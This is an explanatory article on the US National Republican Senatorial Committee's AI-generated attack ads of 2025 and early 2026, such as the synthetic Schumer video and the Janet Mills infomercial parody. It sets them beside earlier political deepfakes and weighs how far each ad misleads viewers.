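# The National Republican Senatorial Committee's AI-generated attack ads before the Talarico deepfake of March 2026

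## The committee, the technology and earlier political fakes

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) is the campaign arm of the Republicans in the US Senate. In 2025 it began publishing attack ads that its staff made partly or wholly with generative AI, software that produces pictures, video or sound from written instructions. The best-known ad shows a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking a sentence that the real Schumer had said only in a print interview. In March 2026 the committee released a longer and more lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas. By then AI fakes had been part of American campaigning for almost three years.

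### The committee and its money

The NRSC describes itself as the only national organisation devoted solely to electing Republicans to the Senate and strengthening their majority. It helps candidates with budgets, election law, fundraising, messaging and research. A sitting senator chairs it. Tim Scott of South Carolina ran unopposed to be chair for the 2026 elections and succeeded Steve Daines of Montana, as The Hill reported in *Tim Scott takes over as NRSC chair for 2026 cycle*. Other senators serve as vice chairs, and paid staff do the daily work. Fox News named Jennifer DeCasper, Scott's longtime chief of staff, as the incoming executive director. Joanna Rodriguez, the communications director, defends the AI ads in public more often than anyone else.

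The Democratic counterpart is the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee (DSCC). Schumer chose Kirsten Gillibrand of New York to lead it for the same cycle, according to The Hill's *Gillibrand to head Senate Democrats' campaign arm*. The DSCC describes much the same work: recruiting candidates, raising money and publicising what it regards as the corruption of Republican senators. It also goes to court over voting rules.

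A party committee supports a whole slate of candidates and can legally accept far more from each donor than a single candidate's campaign can. An individual may give a federal candidate $3,500 per election but may give a national party committee $44,300 a year for its general account, according to the law firm Skadden, in *NRSC v. FEC* (2026). The committee can give only $5,000 per election directly to a candidate. The Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026) describes two other ways it can help. Coordinated spending, which the party plans with the campaign, was capped in 2026 at between $130,600 and about $4.1 million for a Senate race, depending on the state's population. Independent spending has no cap, as long as the party does not coordinate it with the candidate. The Supreme Court struck down the limits on coordinated spending on 30 June 2026, too late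 to affect the ads discussed here, in a suit that the NRSC and others had filed in 2022, according to the Federal Election Commission's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al*.

Outside groups are a third kind of participant. The most common kind, a super PAC, may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend without limit, as long as it stays independent of candidates and parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*. Outside groups therefore face the fewest limits on money, but no elected official has to take responsibility for their ads. An NRSC ad, by contrast, carries the party's name and comes from a committee led by senators. The candidate who stands to benefit can still keep some distance from the ad, which the Congressional Research Service gives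 as one reason a party might prefer independent spending for controversial purchases such as attack ads.

Low cost is a large part of why such a committee would post online videos a year before anyone votes. Republicans told Axios that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Rodriguez told Weigel that AI can save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work" (*As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash*, 2026). The party was not short of money, though. Republican party committees together held $184.1 million at the end of 2025, compared with $124.3 million for the Democratic ones, according to the Congressional Research Service.

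The ads probably ran early because they cost little to run. Television airtime is expensive, and campaigns tend to save for the final weeks, whereas a post on X costs nothing to air and lets staff respond to the same week's news. The committee also loses little if an ad fails. Its AI ads before the Schumer video had drawn only a few thousand views, according to the news outlet NOTUS, which would be a poor return on a television commercial. When an ad causes outrage, the coverage spreads its message further, as the CNN reporter Dale pointed out in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. Dale concluded that the NRSC sees little downside in deepfakes.

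### What counts as a deepfake

A deepfake is realistic video, image or audio, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something that nobody recorded. Synthetic speech is AI-generated audio, with or without a picture, that copies a real person's voice. An invented scene is AI-generated footage of an event that never happened, whether or not a real person appears in it.

An imaginary senator gave a filmed speech about a dam and also wrote in a newsletter that the dam should close. If an ad-maker cuts the speech to its worst eight seconds, darkens the picture and adds ominous music, the result is ordinary editing. It may be unfair, but the senator did say those words on camera. If the ad-maker uses software to copy the senator's voice and read the newsletter aloud, the result is synthetic speech, even if every word is accurate. Footage of the senator blowing up the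 dam would be an invented scene. The voice clip and the footage are both deepfakes if they look or sound real. Turning the senator into a giant beaver that gnaws at the dam is cartoon-like satire, whatever software is used, because nobody will mistake it for a recording.

In 2023 Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting Florida governor Ron DeSantis for president, edited a picture of jets into video of a real DeSantis speech to show a flyover that never happened. AFP treated this as digital editing in *Ron DeSantis ad uses AI-generated photos of Trump, Fauci* (2023). Conventional editing can also deceive, and the word "deepfake" refers to a method and a degree of realism rather than to everything dishonest. AI footage of an anonymous crowd is invented too, but it isn't a deepfake because it impersonates nobody.

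The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone and broadcasting, adopts a dictionary definition of "deepfake" that requires the person to appear to do or say something "not actually done or said". This wording matters for the NRSC's ads because a politician who wrote a sentence has, in a loose sense, said it. An ad-maker can therefore argue that a clip of the politician speaking that sentence misrepresents nothing. Asking whether the clip is a recording of a real performance avoids that dispute, but leaves open whether the clip misleads.

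### How a realistic clip is made

The voice is the easier half of a deepfake to make. The maker feeds a voice-cloning program a sample of the target talking, which for a politician can come from any interview or floor speech. The program reduces the sample to a set of numbers that describe how the voice differs from others in pitch, timbre and pacing. A text-to-speech model then uses those numbers to read out whatever script the maker types. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu told Jacobson and Tuquero for *A pro-Ron DeSantis ad used AI to create Donald Trump's voice* (2023) that the whole process should take less than a few minutes.

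To create the footage, the maker gives a video model a photograph of the target and a written prompt, such as "the senator grins at the camera in a marble hallway". The model has learned from many clips what moving faces and rooms look like. It typically starts with frames of random noise and removes the noise in steps, using the prompt to guide the action and the photograph to set the face and clothes. The result is a few seconds of footage. Some models also generate speech. With others, the maker adds the cloned voice to a silent clip and uses lip-sync software to reshape the mouth to fit the words. An editor then joins the usable takes and adds captions, music and, if the client wants one, an AI label, meaning any notice that AI made the content.

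AI video generators improved during 2025. Earlier models mostly produced silent clips in which hands and faces tended to warp, so making a video of a politician talking required several tools and some patience. Google's Veo 3, released in May, generated dialogue and sound together with the picture, and OpenAI's Sora 2 did the same at the end of September. In October NOTUS reported that AI video had become more convincing and easier to use within months, and that the newest models, including OpenAI's, could cheaply produce realistic images that some users would easily fail to recognise as AI. A few staff members at a campaign committee could now make a plausible video of a politician speaking without a camera crew, an actor or the target's cooperation.

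### Fakes from the 2024 presidential race

On 25 April 2023, about an hour after Joe Biden announced his re-election campaign in a video, the Republican National Committee (RNC), which runs the national party, responded with a 30-second ad. It opens with a strained Biden voice, then imagines China invading Taiwan, 500 regional banks closing, migrants streaming over the border and troops standing outside a shuttered San Francisco. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Artificial Intelligence Enters Political Arena*, called it the first national campaign ad composed entirely of AI-generated images. The RNC labelled the ad "Built entirely with AI imagery" in small white text in the upper left corner, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Republicans counter Biden's reelection bid announcement with dystopian, AI-aided video* (2023). Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank,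 told the paper that presenting the scenes as hypothetical counted in the ad's favour, but that the label could have been more prominent. O'Shaughnessy also thought the RNC could have made the ad without AI. Some Republican ad-makers were unimpressed, and one said real footage would have been stronger.

The DeSantis campaign went further six weeks later, on 5 June 2023, when its rapid response team tweeted a 44-second video attacking Donald Trump, DeSantis's rival for the Republican nomination, for not firing Anthony Fauci. Fauci had been the public face of the government's response to Covid-19. The video includes a collage of six pictures of Trump and Fauci. Three are genuine photographs from March 2020. The other three show Trump embracing Fauci and kissing his cheek, and forensic experts told AFP they were almost certainly AI-generated. In one, the lettering behind the pair was gibberish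 where it should have read "The White House", and in another Trump's left hand seemed to lack a thumb.

These scenes showed real people in past events that never happened, and the campaign hid them among real photographs. Dale noted that the campaign did not label them. The tweet later carried a warning, quoted by Fortune (2023), that the fakes were unmarked. The RNC's viewers, by contrast, could tell that the second Biden term they were shown had not happened yet.

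In July 2023 the super PAC Never Back Down produced the closest forerunner of the Schumer ad. Trump had complained in a written post on Truth Social that Kim Reynolds, the governor of Iowa, would not endorse anyone in the race. The group used AI to read the post aloud in a copy of Trump's voice, and planned to air the ad in Iowa as part of a seven-figure ad buy. Jacobson and Tuquero of the fact-checking site PolitiFact confirmed that the words matched the post but added that a viewer would not know Trump had never spoken them. The group said it had used technology "to give voice to Donald Trump's words". Chris LaCivita, a senior Trump adviser, called the ad a desperate attempt to deceive the public. Lyu found it "not hugely misleading" because it did not twist the message, and thought a cloned voice reading a fake and harmful text would be a worse problem.

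That worse case came on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary. Thousands of voters answered the phone to a voice like Biden's, which used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and urged them to save their vote for November. The message did not disclose that the voice was artificial. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. He was then working for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination. Phillips denied any knowledge of the scheme and disavowed the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

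The FCC's investigation documented how little time and money the fake took. Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. The magician used ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. The price was $150. By 7:12 the next evening, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls. The number on the recipients' screens led to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved.

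Kramer admitted organising the calls and said they were meant as a warning about AI. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, an offence that does not depend on what a call contains, although the FCC regarded the cloned voice as possible further evidence of intent to defraud. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). Kramer told the Associated Press that the FCC would not get its money. After Kramer failed to appear in a civil suit, a federal court entered a default judgment and permanently barred Kramer from sending deceptive AI robocalls, according to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs.

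### Early 2025

When Scott's team took over at the NRSC, a convincing fake voice cost about as much as dinner for two, but convincing fake video was still hard to get. Early that year, a candidate in a local Texas election used AI to depict an opponent in an ad, and NOTUS judged that the images were still easy to identify as AI.

Few rules covered AI-generated political videos, though some states had passed deepfake laws. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls covered AI clones, but the decision did not apply to videos on social media. Ramer reported that the agency was working on further AI rules when Trump won the presidency, and that it later showed signs of a possible shift towards looser regulation. Kramer's fine for falsifying caller ID offered little guidance to a party committee posting videos under its own name.

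## Ads built from invented scenes: Cooper, Mills and Ossoff

The NRSC's first known AI ad came out in September 2025, when Scott's team had been in charge for most of a year. NOTUS mentioned it a month later as an AI music video, without giving a title or target. The committee may have used AI earlier without anyone noticing, most easily for narration. Listeners could compare the RNC's strained Biden voice with his real one, but an AI narrator doesn't imitate a known person and can sound just like a hired announcer.

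By the end of December, the committee had released four more ads. They attack Roy Cooper, a former governor of North Carolina running for the Senate; Janet Mills, the governor of Maine, who was seeking the Democratic nomination to face Senator Susan Collins; and Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia up for re-election. All four rely on scenes the committee made up, unlike the Schumer video, which came out in the middle of this run and relies on something Schumer had said.

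| Date | Ad | Target | Synthetic material |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI music video | Not reported | Not reported |
| Probably September or October 2025 | "Democrat's Favorite Shotgun Rider" | Roy Cooper | Part of the ad, probably the diner scenes |
| 14 October 2025 | "No Thanks, Janet" | Janet Mills | Part of the ad, probably the grumbling residents |
| About 5 December 2025 | "Team Ossoff" | Jon Ossoff | Two sportscasters and clips of immigrants |
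| December 2025, by the 22nd | "The Janet Mills Collection" | Janet Mills | A Mills double, children, a shop, a running track and a hospital |

Some of these dates are inferred. The NRSC's text for the Cooper ad refers to weeks of criticism over a young woman's murder, presumably the killing of Iryna Zarutska in Charlotte in August 2025, which would put the ad in early autumn. The radio station WCBM (2025) reproduced a dated post for "No Thanks, Janet", and Townhall's *'No Thanks, Janet!' NRSC Comes Out Swinging Against Janet Mills Bid* (2025) appeared the same day. Thomas (2025) covered "Team Ossoff" for the conservative outlet Newsmax on 6 December, in *NRSC Ad Accuses Sen. Jon Ossoff of Backing Violent Immigrants*. The ad was released the day before, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

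### Which ads used AI

The committee's press releases are only a partly reliable guide to its use of AI. For "Shotgun Rider" and "No Thanks, Janet", the committee stated that it had used AI software to generate the ad "in part", without specifying which parts. The release for "The Janet Mills Collection" has no such statement, although AI supplied most of what the viewer sees, so a release that doesn't mention AI is little evidence that the ad was made without it.

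This makes a few other ads hard to classify. One is a parody of ASMR, the genre of whispered recordings that people play to relax, in which a soft voice welcomes listeners to "another tax trauma session" under Mills. Townhall's *How the NRSC Is Quietly Telling Everyone That Maine's Janet Mills* refers to the uproar over a tattoo on Graham Platner, Mills's rival for the nomination, so the ad came out no earlier than late October 2025. Neither that article nor the NRSC's release mentions AI. A person could easily have recorded the script, so the ad doesn't belong on the list without some sign that AI made part of it.

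Two ads from Halloween 2025 share most of a script about the government shutdown. One targets Ossoff, and the other targets the Michigan Democrats Haley Stevens, Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed. In both, Schumer says "It gets better for us", the line from the print interview, so the ads probably reuse the synthetic Schumer. It is unclear whether AI also made the other characters.

An ad styled as a video game, again aimed at the Democrats running in Michigan, did use AI. Axios listed it in April 2026 among more than half a dozen AI spots from the committee but gave no release date, so it could have come out before or after the Talarico video in March. The NRSC released the clip of Cooper outside a women's bathroom after the Talarico video, on 30 March 2026, nine years to the day after Cooper signed the repeal of North Carolina's bathroom law.

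Senate Republican advertising had put opponents in invented scenes before. In spring 2025 One Nation, an outside group tied to the party's main Senate super PAC, paid for a television ad in which an Ossoff look-alike dunks a basketball over a female player. Georgia viewers presumably knew the scene was invented. The ad responded to Ossoff's vote against a bill on transgender athletes, according to The Advocate's *Senate Republicans are trying to tie Democrat Jon Ossoff to anti-trans smear*, which does not mention AI. One Nation ran the ad during the Final Four and the Masters as part of a multimillion-dollar campaign.

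### Invented bystanders

The joke in "Democrat's Favorite Shotgun Rider" is that Cooper has spent 37 years in the front passenger seat of Democratic politics. The narrator says Cooper "has been chauffeured around North Carolina for years" and so naturally knows what the state needs, then lists what he supposedly did with that knowledge: raised taxes, released violent criminals, closed schools for over a year and "let men compete in women's sports". A diner patron says "Huh?" The narrator moves on to the Biden administration's hurricane response, which Cooper praised. A waitress shouts "Don't let him in!" and Cooper's driver suggests trying the other place.

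Cooper has no lines in the script. The ad shows him on an invented trip to a diner, but it seems unlikely that anyone would repeat the trip as news. The claims that could change a vote are all in the narration, and voters can check them as they would the claims in any other ad.

The line about criminals fits a standing Republican attack, which the Washington Examiner's *Republican PAC rips into Roy Cooper for inmates' early release* traces to Cooper's approval of early release for nearly 3,500 prisoners in a Covid-19 settlement. "Let men compete in women's sports" compresses Cooper's veto of a bill barring transgender athletes. His explanation, in a news article that the NRSC reposted, was that parents, schools and athletic groups were already dealing with the matter. Both lines leave out a great deal, and would leave out just as much if a hired actress had played the waitress.

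"No Thanks, Janet" relies more on its bystanders. The committee released it, along with a small website, just before Mills entered the Senate race. The narrator lists complaints about housing costs, groceries, electricity, insurance and school rankings, and after each one somebody mutters "Thanks, Janet" or "Gee thanks, Janet." The NRSC's transcript lists these people as Speakers 1 to 5. They are the most likely candidates for the part of the ad made with AI.

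The ad could modestly mislead viewers, because it imitates street interviews and they might think five Mainers were annoyed enough to complain on camera. Campaigns do film real constituents for such ads, and finding willing people takes some effort. AI removes that effort, along with the small amount of evidence that a real complaint provides. Still, actors have played disgruntled citizens in political ads for decades, and the speakers in this one make no claims beyond their displeasure.

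An outside group supporting Chris Carr for governor of Georgia used two AI "actors" against a rival, Burt Jones, without disclosing that they were fake. The group's spokesman defended the practice by saying, "What's real are the facts." A columnist at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution replied that this "isn't really the point". The spokesman has a decent case when the synthetic person is a man muttering about his electricity bill, but not when the person claims to have seen something. An AI nurse's account of losing a patient after the governor closed the ward would be false testimony, even if the governor really did close the ward.

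The two lines that the transcript of "No Thanks, Janet" gives to Mills are more troublesome. The first, "I'll never raise taxes", is probably a real recording, since the committee reused it in the ASMR ad and its release for that ad describes repeated pledges of the kind. The second, "Welcome home", comes straight after the narrator's charge that Mills "pushed to make Maine a sanctuary state for criminal illegal immigrants", and the release gives no occasion on which Mills said it.

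The clip of Mills saying "Welcome home" is most likely real. If she was speaking to, say, returning soldiers, the ad-makers changed the clip's meaning by placing it beside other footage, which is a very old editing trick. The words could instead be synthetic speech with no original recording. When an ad is labelled only as made "in part" by AI, viewers can't tell whether the governor's voice is recorded or which of the five other people exist, if any. Mixing real and generated material can even help the ad-maker, since a genuine clip of Mills makes the surrounding material look more like documentary footage.

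The ad also makes a stronger charge against Mills than the list of failures that accompanies the script, an exaggeration that did not require AI. In the list, the committee accuses her of "letting Maine become a sanctuary state", which is a complaint about inaction. In the ad, the narrator says she is actively pushing for it.

### The sportscasters of "Team Ossoff"

The committee timed "Team Ossoff" to coincide with the University of Georgia's appearance in the Southeastern Conference championship game on Saturday 6 December 2025, which offered about as large an audience as the state has. In the ad, two sportscasters sit as if at the edge of a football field, with an immigration detention facility behind them. One says, "Let's meet the illegals on Team Ossoff," and the ad presents a line-up of immigrants whom police or prosecutors have accused of violent crimes, some of whom have since been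 convicted.

Both men at the desk are AI-generated. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's columnist thought they looked "perfectly real to the naked eye" and found the ad "instructive and disturbing". After Mike Collins's deepfake of Ossoff, CBS News interviewed voters on the street in Atlanta for *Can you spot an AI political ad?*, and most said they couldn't tell when a political ad used AI. The interviews weren't a survey, but the answers aren't surprising.

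A viewer might well think the sportscasters are real people, but would find it harder to believe the broadcast is real, because no sports programme introduces murderers as a team from outside a detention centre. The presenters serve roughly as on-screen narrators. They would be a bigger problem at a news desk, reporting an arrest or an election result, since viewers do believe such news from presenters they don't recognise.

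The clips of the immigrants show real people, though they have had less attention than the men at the desk. Thomas identifies one as Jose Antonio Ibarra, whom a judge convicted in November 2024 of murdering Laken Riley, a 22-year-old nursing student, and sentenced to life without parole. Prosecutors in Cobb County had charged another with killing Camillia Williams, a 52-year-old woman from Marietta, in March 2025, but he had not been convicted. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the videos of these men are AI-generated.

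These clips are also deepfakes if they look realistic, and how much they mislead depends on what they show the person doing. A clip of a man turning to face the camera, like a player at the start of a game, adds little to a police photograph. A clip of the same man in handcuffs, or near the place where the victim died, would look like evidence, and viewers have good reason to think such evidence might exist because the crimes and charges are real. Misleading viewers in this way matters more for a defendant still awaiting trial than for Ossoff.

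The ad's central claim about Ossoff is that he wants these men on his side. The columnist called this claim wrong. According to the Washington Examiner's *Jon Ossoff hit on border security in new ad*, Ossoff had backed the Laken Riley Act, which is named after Ibarra's victim and requires the authorities to detain immigrants in the country illegally who are charged with or convicted of theft-related offences. The committee has since accused Ossoff of flip-flopping on that law. In the statement Thomas quotes, Rodriguez says Ossoff is doing all he can to obstruct Trump's deportation of violent immigrants.

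"Team Ossoff" uses a pun to equate opposing a deportation policy with wanting a particular murderer on your team, though the two are quite different. An ad-maker in 1988 could have done the same with mugshots and a deep voice. AI made the ad look as polished as a sports broadcast, which probably made it more fun to watch and share.

The ad carried a small AI notice, and the press release also mentioned AI. Newsmax's story described the video and named the crimes but did not mention AI, and the NRSC then reposted that story on its own website. Readers who learned of the ad from that story would have had no reason to suspect that any of it was synthetic.

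### Janet Mills and the estrogen kit

"The Janet Mills Collection" goes furthest of the five because it shows the opponent herself doing things. It imitates a 1990s infomercial. A woman who looks much like Mills, though not exactly, stands in a department store while a narrator introduces "a shocking collection of policies". *AI-Driven Attack Ad Puts Maine Governor Janet Mills at Center* (Harikrishnan A, 2025) describes the scenes. In one, a boy outruns several girls on a track while the synthetic Mills times the race. In another, she hands a young boy in the store a box of syringes labeled the "No-Parent-Permission-Required Estrogen Kit", and a still younger child then injects himself. Finally, she drinks champagne in a hospital, wearing a fur coat. The ad ends with a real picture of Mills.

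The NRSC paired each of these with a piece of Mills's record. She supported letting transgender girls compete on girls' teams. She signed a law that, in the committee's words, "allows minors to take estrogen without their parents' knowledge". Her sister Dora is an executive at MaineHealth, which the committee calls the largest provider of transgender treatment for minors in the state.

LGBTQ Nation's *Republicans make deepfake AI video of Democrat* argued that the committee couldn't use real video of Mills giving children syringes "because that never happened". Harikrishnan A made the broader and more damaging charge that the ad shows Mills taking actions and backing policies that she had not supported.

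There is a fairly good answer to the first objection. Governors don't sell hormones in department stores, and a product line called the "Family Enrichment Ensemble" is plainly a joke. The likeness is also loose enough that many Mainers would notice something off. Someone who sees only the two seconds with the syringes, with the sound off, could be confused, but most people who watch the whole ad will recognise a spoof. The committee could reasonably say that it was mocking a policy record and that everybody could see that.

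Recognising a spoof doesn't tell viewers how much it exaggerates, and satire works best when the audience already knows the facts. Most voters have never read a Maine statute on consent to medical treatment, so they will come away from the kit scene with a wrong idea of the law. The committee's own supporting links, as Harikrishnan A reports them, concern older teenagers who may obtain certain services without parental consent in limited cases. Doctors do not give hormone therapy to young children at all. The word "minors" in the press release covers both a 17-year-old and a six-year-old, but the committee chose to show a small boy in the video.

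In a report on Republican ads about transgender issues, carried by PBS, PolitiFact stated that any medical care for transgender minors requires parental consent. That is too sweeping for Maine if the law has the exception that the NRSC's links describe. A voter who thinks no 17-year-old should start hormones without a parent's agreement disagrees with Mills, and the NRSC could have made an honest ad about that.

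The track race raises a milder form of the same problem. The narrator says "biological males", a phrase Republicans apply to transgender girls, and Harikrishnan A objects that the ad passes off transgender girls as boys. In print, each side can describe the same athlete in its own words, but the committee had to choose what the athlete looked like on screen. It showed a boy, so the viewer sees the committee's side of the argument as fact before noticing that there is a dispute.

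The champagne scene is the weakest of the three. Mills's sister's senior job at a large hospital system raises fair questions about conflicts of interest, but it is not evidence that the Mills family made money from these treatments. Harikrishnan A found no explanation in the ad of how the family would have profited. Without the hospital scene, the ad would have needed a number or a document to support the accusation.

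### Illustrating a policy and inventing conduct

Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, has proposed letting candidates sue over "materially deceptive" AI ads, and has also been the target of some. She told Weigel that AI ads using her face were tolerable when they were based in fact. But she objected to a picture from an outside group that placed her with Trump and his cabinet member Kristi Noem, "because that's just never happened".

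Counting every invented scene as a lie is an appealing test, but it's too broad, because most political cartoons would fail it too. Ossoff never dunked on anyone, and Cooper's driver never pulled away from that diner. Dale reported that during the Texas Republican Senate primary, John Cornyn's campaign also put a rival in fake scenes with a Pomeranian to suggest the rival was a "show dog". It seems better to ask whether viewers could believe the event took place and, separately, whether the claim it stands for is true.

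The DeSantis campaign's pictures of Trump embracing Fauci fail the first question badly because they show a fabricated embrace that could have happened. The dunk easily passes the first question, so the remaining dispute is over what the bill Ossoff opposed would have done. The Mills ad mostly passes the first question but does poorly on the second.

Realism can turn an ad from satire into a convincing fake, and makers can now largely choose how realistic their ads look. Michigan Public (2026) found that campaigns in Michigan were producing over-the-top AI satire, such as a Senate candidate with added muscles and a candidate for governor chasing Democrats with a tractor, rather than the convincing fakes that people had feared. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state legislator, pointed out on the same programme that the makers of one such video could easily have made the people in it look very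 real.

The committee's scenes are rather restrained compared with a tractor chase. They take place in a shop, on a running track and in a diner, all places where politicians go. The bathroom clip of March 2026 is even more plausible. It shows Cooper outside a women's bathroom beside a bearded man with purple hair, and it could pass for a badly judged photo opportunity, so viewers may need the joking AI disclaimer that the committee added. Cooper did sign the repeal that the clip is about, but he never posed for the picture.

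Both Mills ads were meant to help Susan Collins. Asked in April 2026 about a later NRSC deepfake of Platner, her campaign told the Bangor Daily News (2026) that AI ads "should be clearly labeled and should not be materially deceptive". "No Thanks, Janet" comes reasonably close to meeting that standard if "Welcome home" is a real clip, but "The Janet Mills Collection" does not. Its press release never mentions AI, and a voter who believed the ad's account of Maine's law would think small children could get estrogen without asking their parents.

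## Printed words turned into synthetic speech: Schumer and Talarico

The NRSC released its deepfake of Chuck Schumer on 17 October 2025, three days after "No Thanks, Janet". Its March 2026 deepfake of James Talarico also turned printed words into speech, but it was more convincing and used more than twenty times as many words.

### What Schumer said

The federal government had been partly closed since 1 October, after Senate Democrats rejected a stopgap funding bill. They wanted health care changes in return for their votes, above all an extension of enhanced subsidies for insurance bought under Obamacare. On Wednesday 8 October, Schumer discussed the standoff in his Capitol office with reporters from Punchbowl News, a newsletter about Congress. He told them, "Every day gets better for us." Punchbowl News' *Why Schumer thinks Dems have momentum* led with the interview the next morning.

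Schumer went on to explain what was getting better. Democrats had expected health care to be "the focal point" when government funding ran out and had prepared for it. The Republican theory, as Schumer put it, was "threaten us, bamboozle us, and we would submit in a day or two". That had not happened. Three Democratic senators had broken ranks at the start, but no others had followed, and the mass layoffs Trump officials had threatened hadn't come. Schumer also had a personal reason to sound confident, because he had taken heavy criticism in March for helping Republicans fund the government.

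So "us" meant the Democrats, and "better" meant their political position. Later in the interview Schumer said, "It is still a hard fight," which the reporters took as a reference to the pain of a shutdown. He then repeated the boast more mildly, saying "every day we're getting better and better as the message sinks in".

The full interview only partly excuses Schumer. He mentioned "the pain that's caused" to point out that voters blamed Trump for it. He was describing the political benefit of a crisis that was about to cost people their pay, and Republicans had a fair complaint about that. Punchbowl News later called the remark "a major gaffe".

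Republicans also exploited the quote without AI. The Senate Republican leader's office put it in plain text at the top of a press release, *As Democrats’ Government Shutdown Drags On, Leader Schumer and Progressives Celebrate* (2025). The release is as hostile as its title, but it also prints Schumer's follow-up about health care and planning ahead, so a reader could work out what he had been talking about.

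### The 30-second ad

The NRSC's video opens on a synthetic Schumer saying the line in what looks like a harshly lit Senate hallway, as if he were taking questions from the press. A narrator says that Schumer thinks playing with people's livelihoods "is just a game" and adds, "When asked about the government shutdown, Schumer said." The synthetic Schumer repeats the line, and the narrator asks, "Really Chuck, how's that?"

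Real footage follows. One reporter describes military families waiting in line at what an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) identified as a food bank. Another reports control towers shutting down. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, warns that food assistance for low-income women and small children will lapse, and Senator Ted Cruz blames Democrats for wanting free health care for "illegal aliens". At the end, the narrator says the shutdown is making things worse "and Democrats love it", over a close-up of the synthetic Schumer grinning widely. The Associated Press called the grin "some artistic license".

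The narrator asks how every day could be getting better. Schumer would presumably have given the answer he had already given Punchbowl, that his side had prepared and was holding together. The ad-makers replaced that answer with a food line. This edit probably changed the sentence's meaning more than the software did.

The ad also made the remark seem more recent than it was. Schumer made it nine days before the release, when federal workers had yet to miss a pay cheque. They missed one in the week the ad came out, and the NRSC's press release said in the present tense that Schumer "is celebrating" while they go unpaid. The generated footage of him in a hallway looked as if it had been shot that day, whereas a quotation in a newsletter carries a date.

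Some of the ad's genuine clips also have problems, which a viewer checking only for AI would miss. Punchbowl News had reported on 9 October that the administration would try to use tariff revenue to support the food programme Leavitt warned about. Punchbowl's account of the Democrats' demands is about insurance subsidies and differs greatly from Cruz's version.

### Reach and cost

The committee's earlier AI ads had attracted little attention. The Schumer video had almost 500,000 views on X by the afternoon of its release, according to NOTUS, and Rodriguez put the figure at over 1.7 million the following week. In a statement to NOTUS, Rodriguez compared this with the "100,000+" Punchbowl subscribers who had seen the quote in print, and said the committee had done this "for $0".

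The comparison overstates the video's reach. A view on social media may last only a couple of seconds as somebody scrolls past, whereas people who subscribe to a newsletter about Congress probably read it. The Senate Republican leader's office had also helped spread the quote beyond those subscribers before the ad existed. And some viewers must have watched the video because they had read criticism of it. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) found critics at right-leaning outlets as well as elsewhere. Jon Levine of the Washington Free Beacon wrote that "we are at the doorstep of a terrifying new world", and Ramsey Touchberry of the Washington Examiner called the video "a slippery slope".

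Zero dollars can't be the full cost, since the committee pays its staff and somebody had to write, generate and edit the ad. Rodriguez may have meant that the NRSC hired no outside firm, bought no advertising, or both. Staff time adds little, though. If one employee on $40 an hour spent an eight-hour day on the video, it cost $320, or about 19 cents per thousand views, and even ten times that would be cheap.

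The view count doesn't show whether the video changed any minds. In The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*, Democratic strategist Max Flugrath cites an NBC News poll from a week later, in which 52 percent of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown and 42 percent blamed Democrats. He takes this as a sign that the deepfake did well on X but had little success elsewhere. That may be right, but a single poll can't separate the effect of one 30-second video from everything else voters heard that month. The ad could have helped Republicans slightly even though more voters still blamed them.

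### The Halloween ad in Michigan

In the committee's Halloween ad about Michigan, Schumer's line became "It gets better for us." The NRSC (2025) press release for the ad doesn't mention AI. Its transcript labels the speaker "Schumer", while the transcript of the earlier ad labels him "AI-Chuck Schumer".

The voice is almost certainly synthetic, because Punchbowl published no audio or video of the interview and the release supports the line by citing the Punchbowl quote. It is less clear that the committee used the same clip, because the words differ. The most likely explanation is careless transcription, since the NRSC's transcripts contain slips, including a misspelling of Talarico's name. The staff may instead have generated a new clip with a new sentence.

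If the transcript is accurate, the small change matters. The narrator has just said that Schumer and Michigan Democrats want Washington "shut down", so "It gets better for us" sounds like a comment on the shutdown itself. Schumer also isn't known to have said that sentence, so the committee could no longer claim to be quoting him exactly.

### The "own words" defence

Rodriguez defended the October video in statements to NPR, the Associated Press and NOTUS. Nobody at the committee set the defence out as a formal argument, but the pieces fit together like this:

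- The words are Schumer's own.
- The video changes only the medium, from print to picture and sound.
- An on-screen notice informs viewers that AI made the footage.
- Therefore the video deceives nobody.

The claim that Schumer said these words is true. Senator Elizabeth Warren told NOTUS that AI "should not be used to put words in anyone's mouth", but the committee can reply that Schumer had already said them. The words lack their context, but so do most quotations in attack ads, and a politician who says something quotable can't expect opponents to include the explanation. The repetition is also a minor offence, because although Schumer used those exact words only once, as far as the article shows, he said nearly the same thing a second time.

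Turning a printed quote into synthetic speech changes more than the medium. Print has no tone of voice, so whoever makes the video has to choose one, along with a face, a setting and a moment to smile. The same six words are a tactician's assessment if Schumer says them flatly across a desk, but gloating if he pauses and grins. Punchbowl described him as "bullish", so a confident delivery is a reasonable guess, but its article does not mention a grin. The NRSC's staff chose to add one and show it in close-up.

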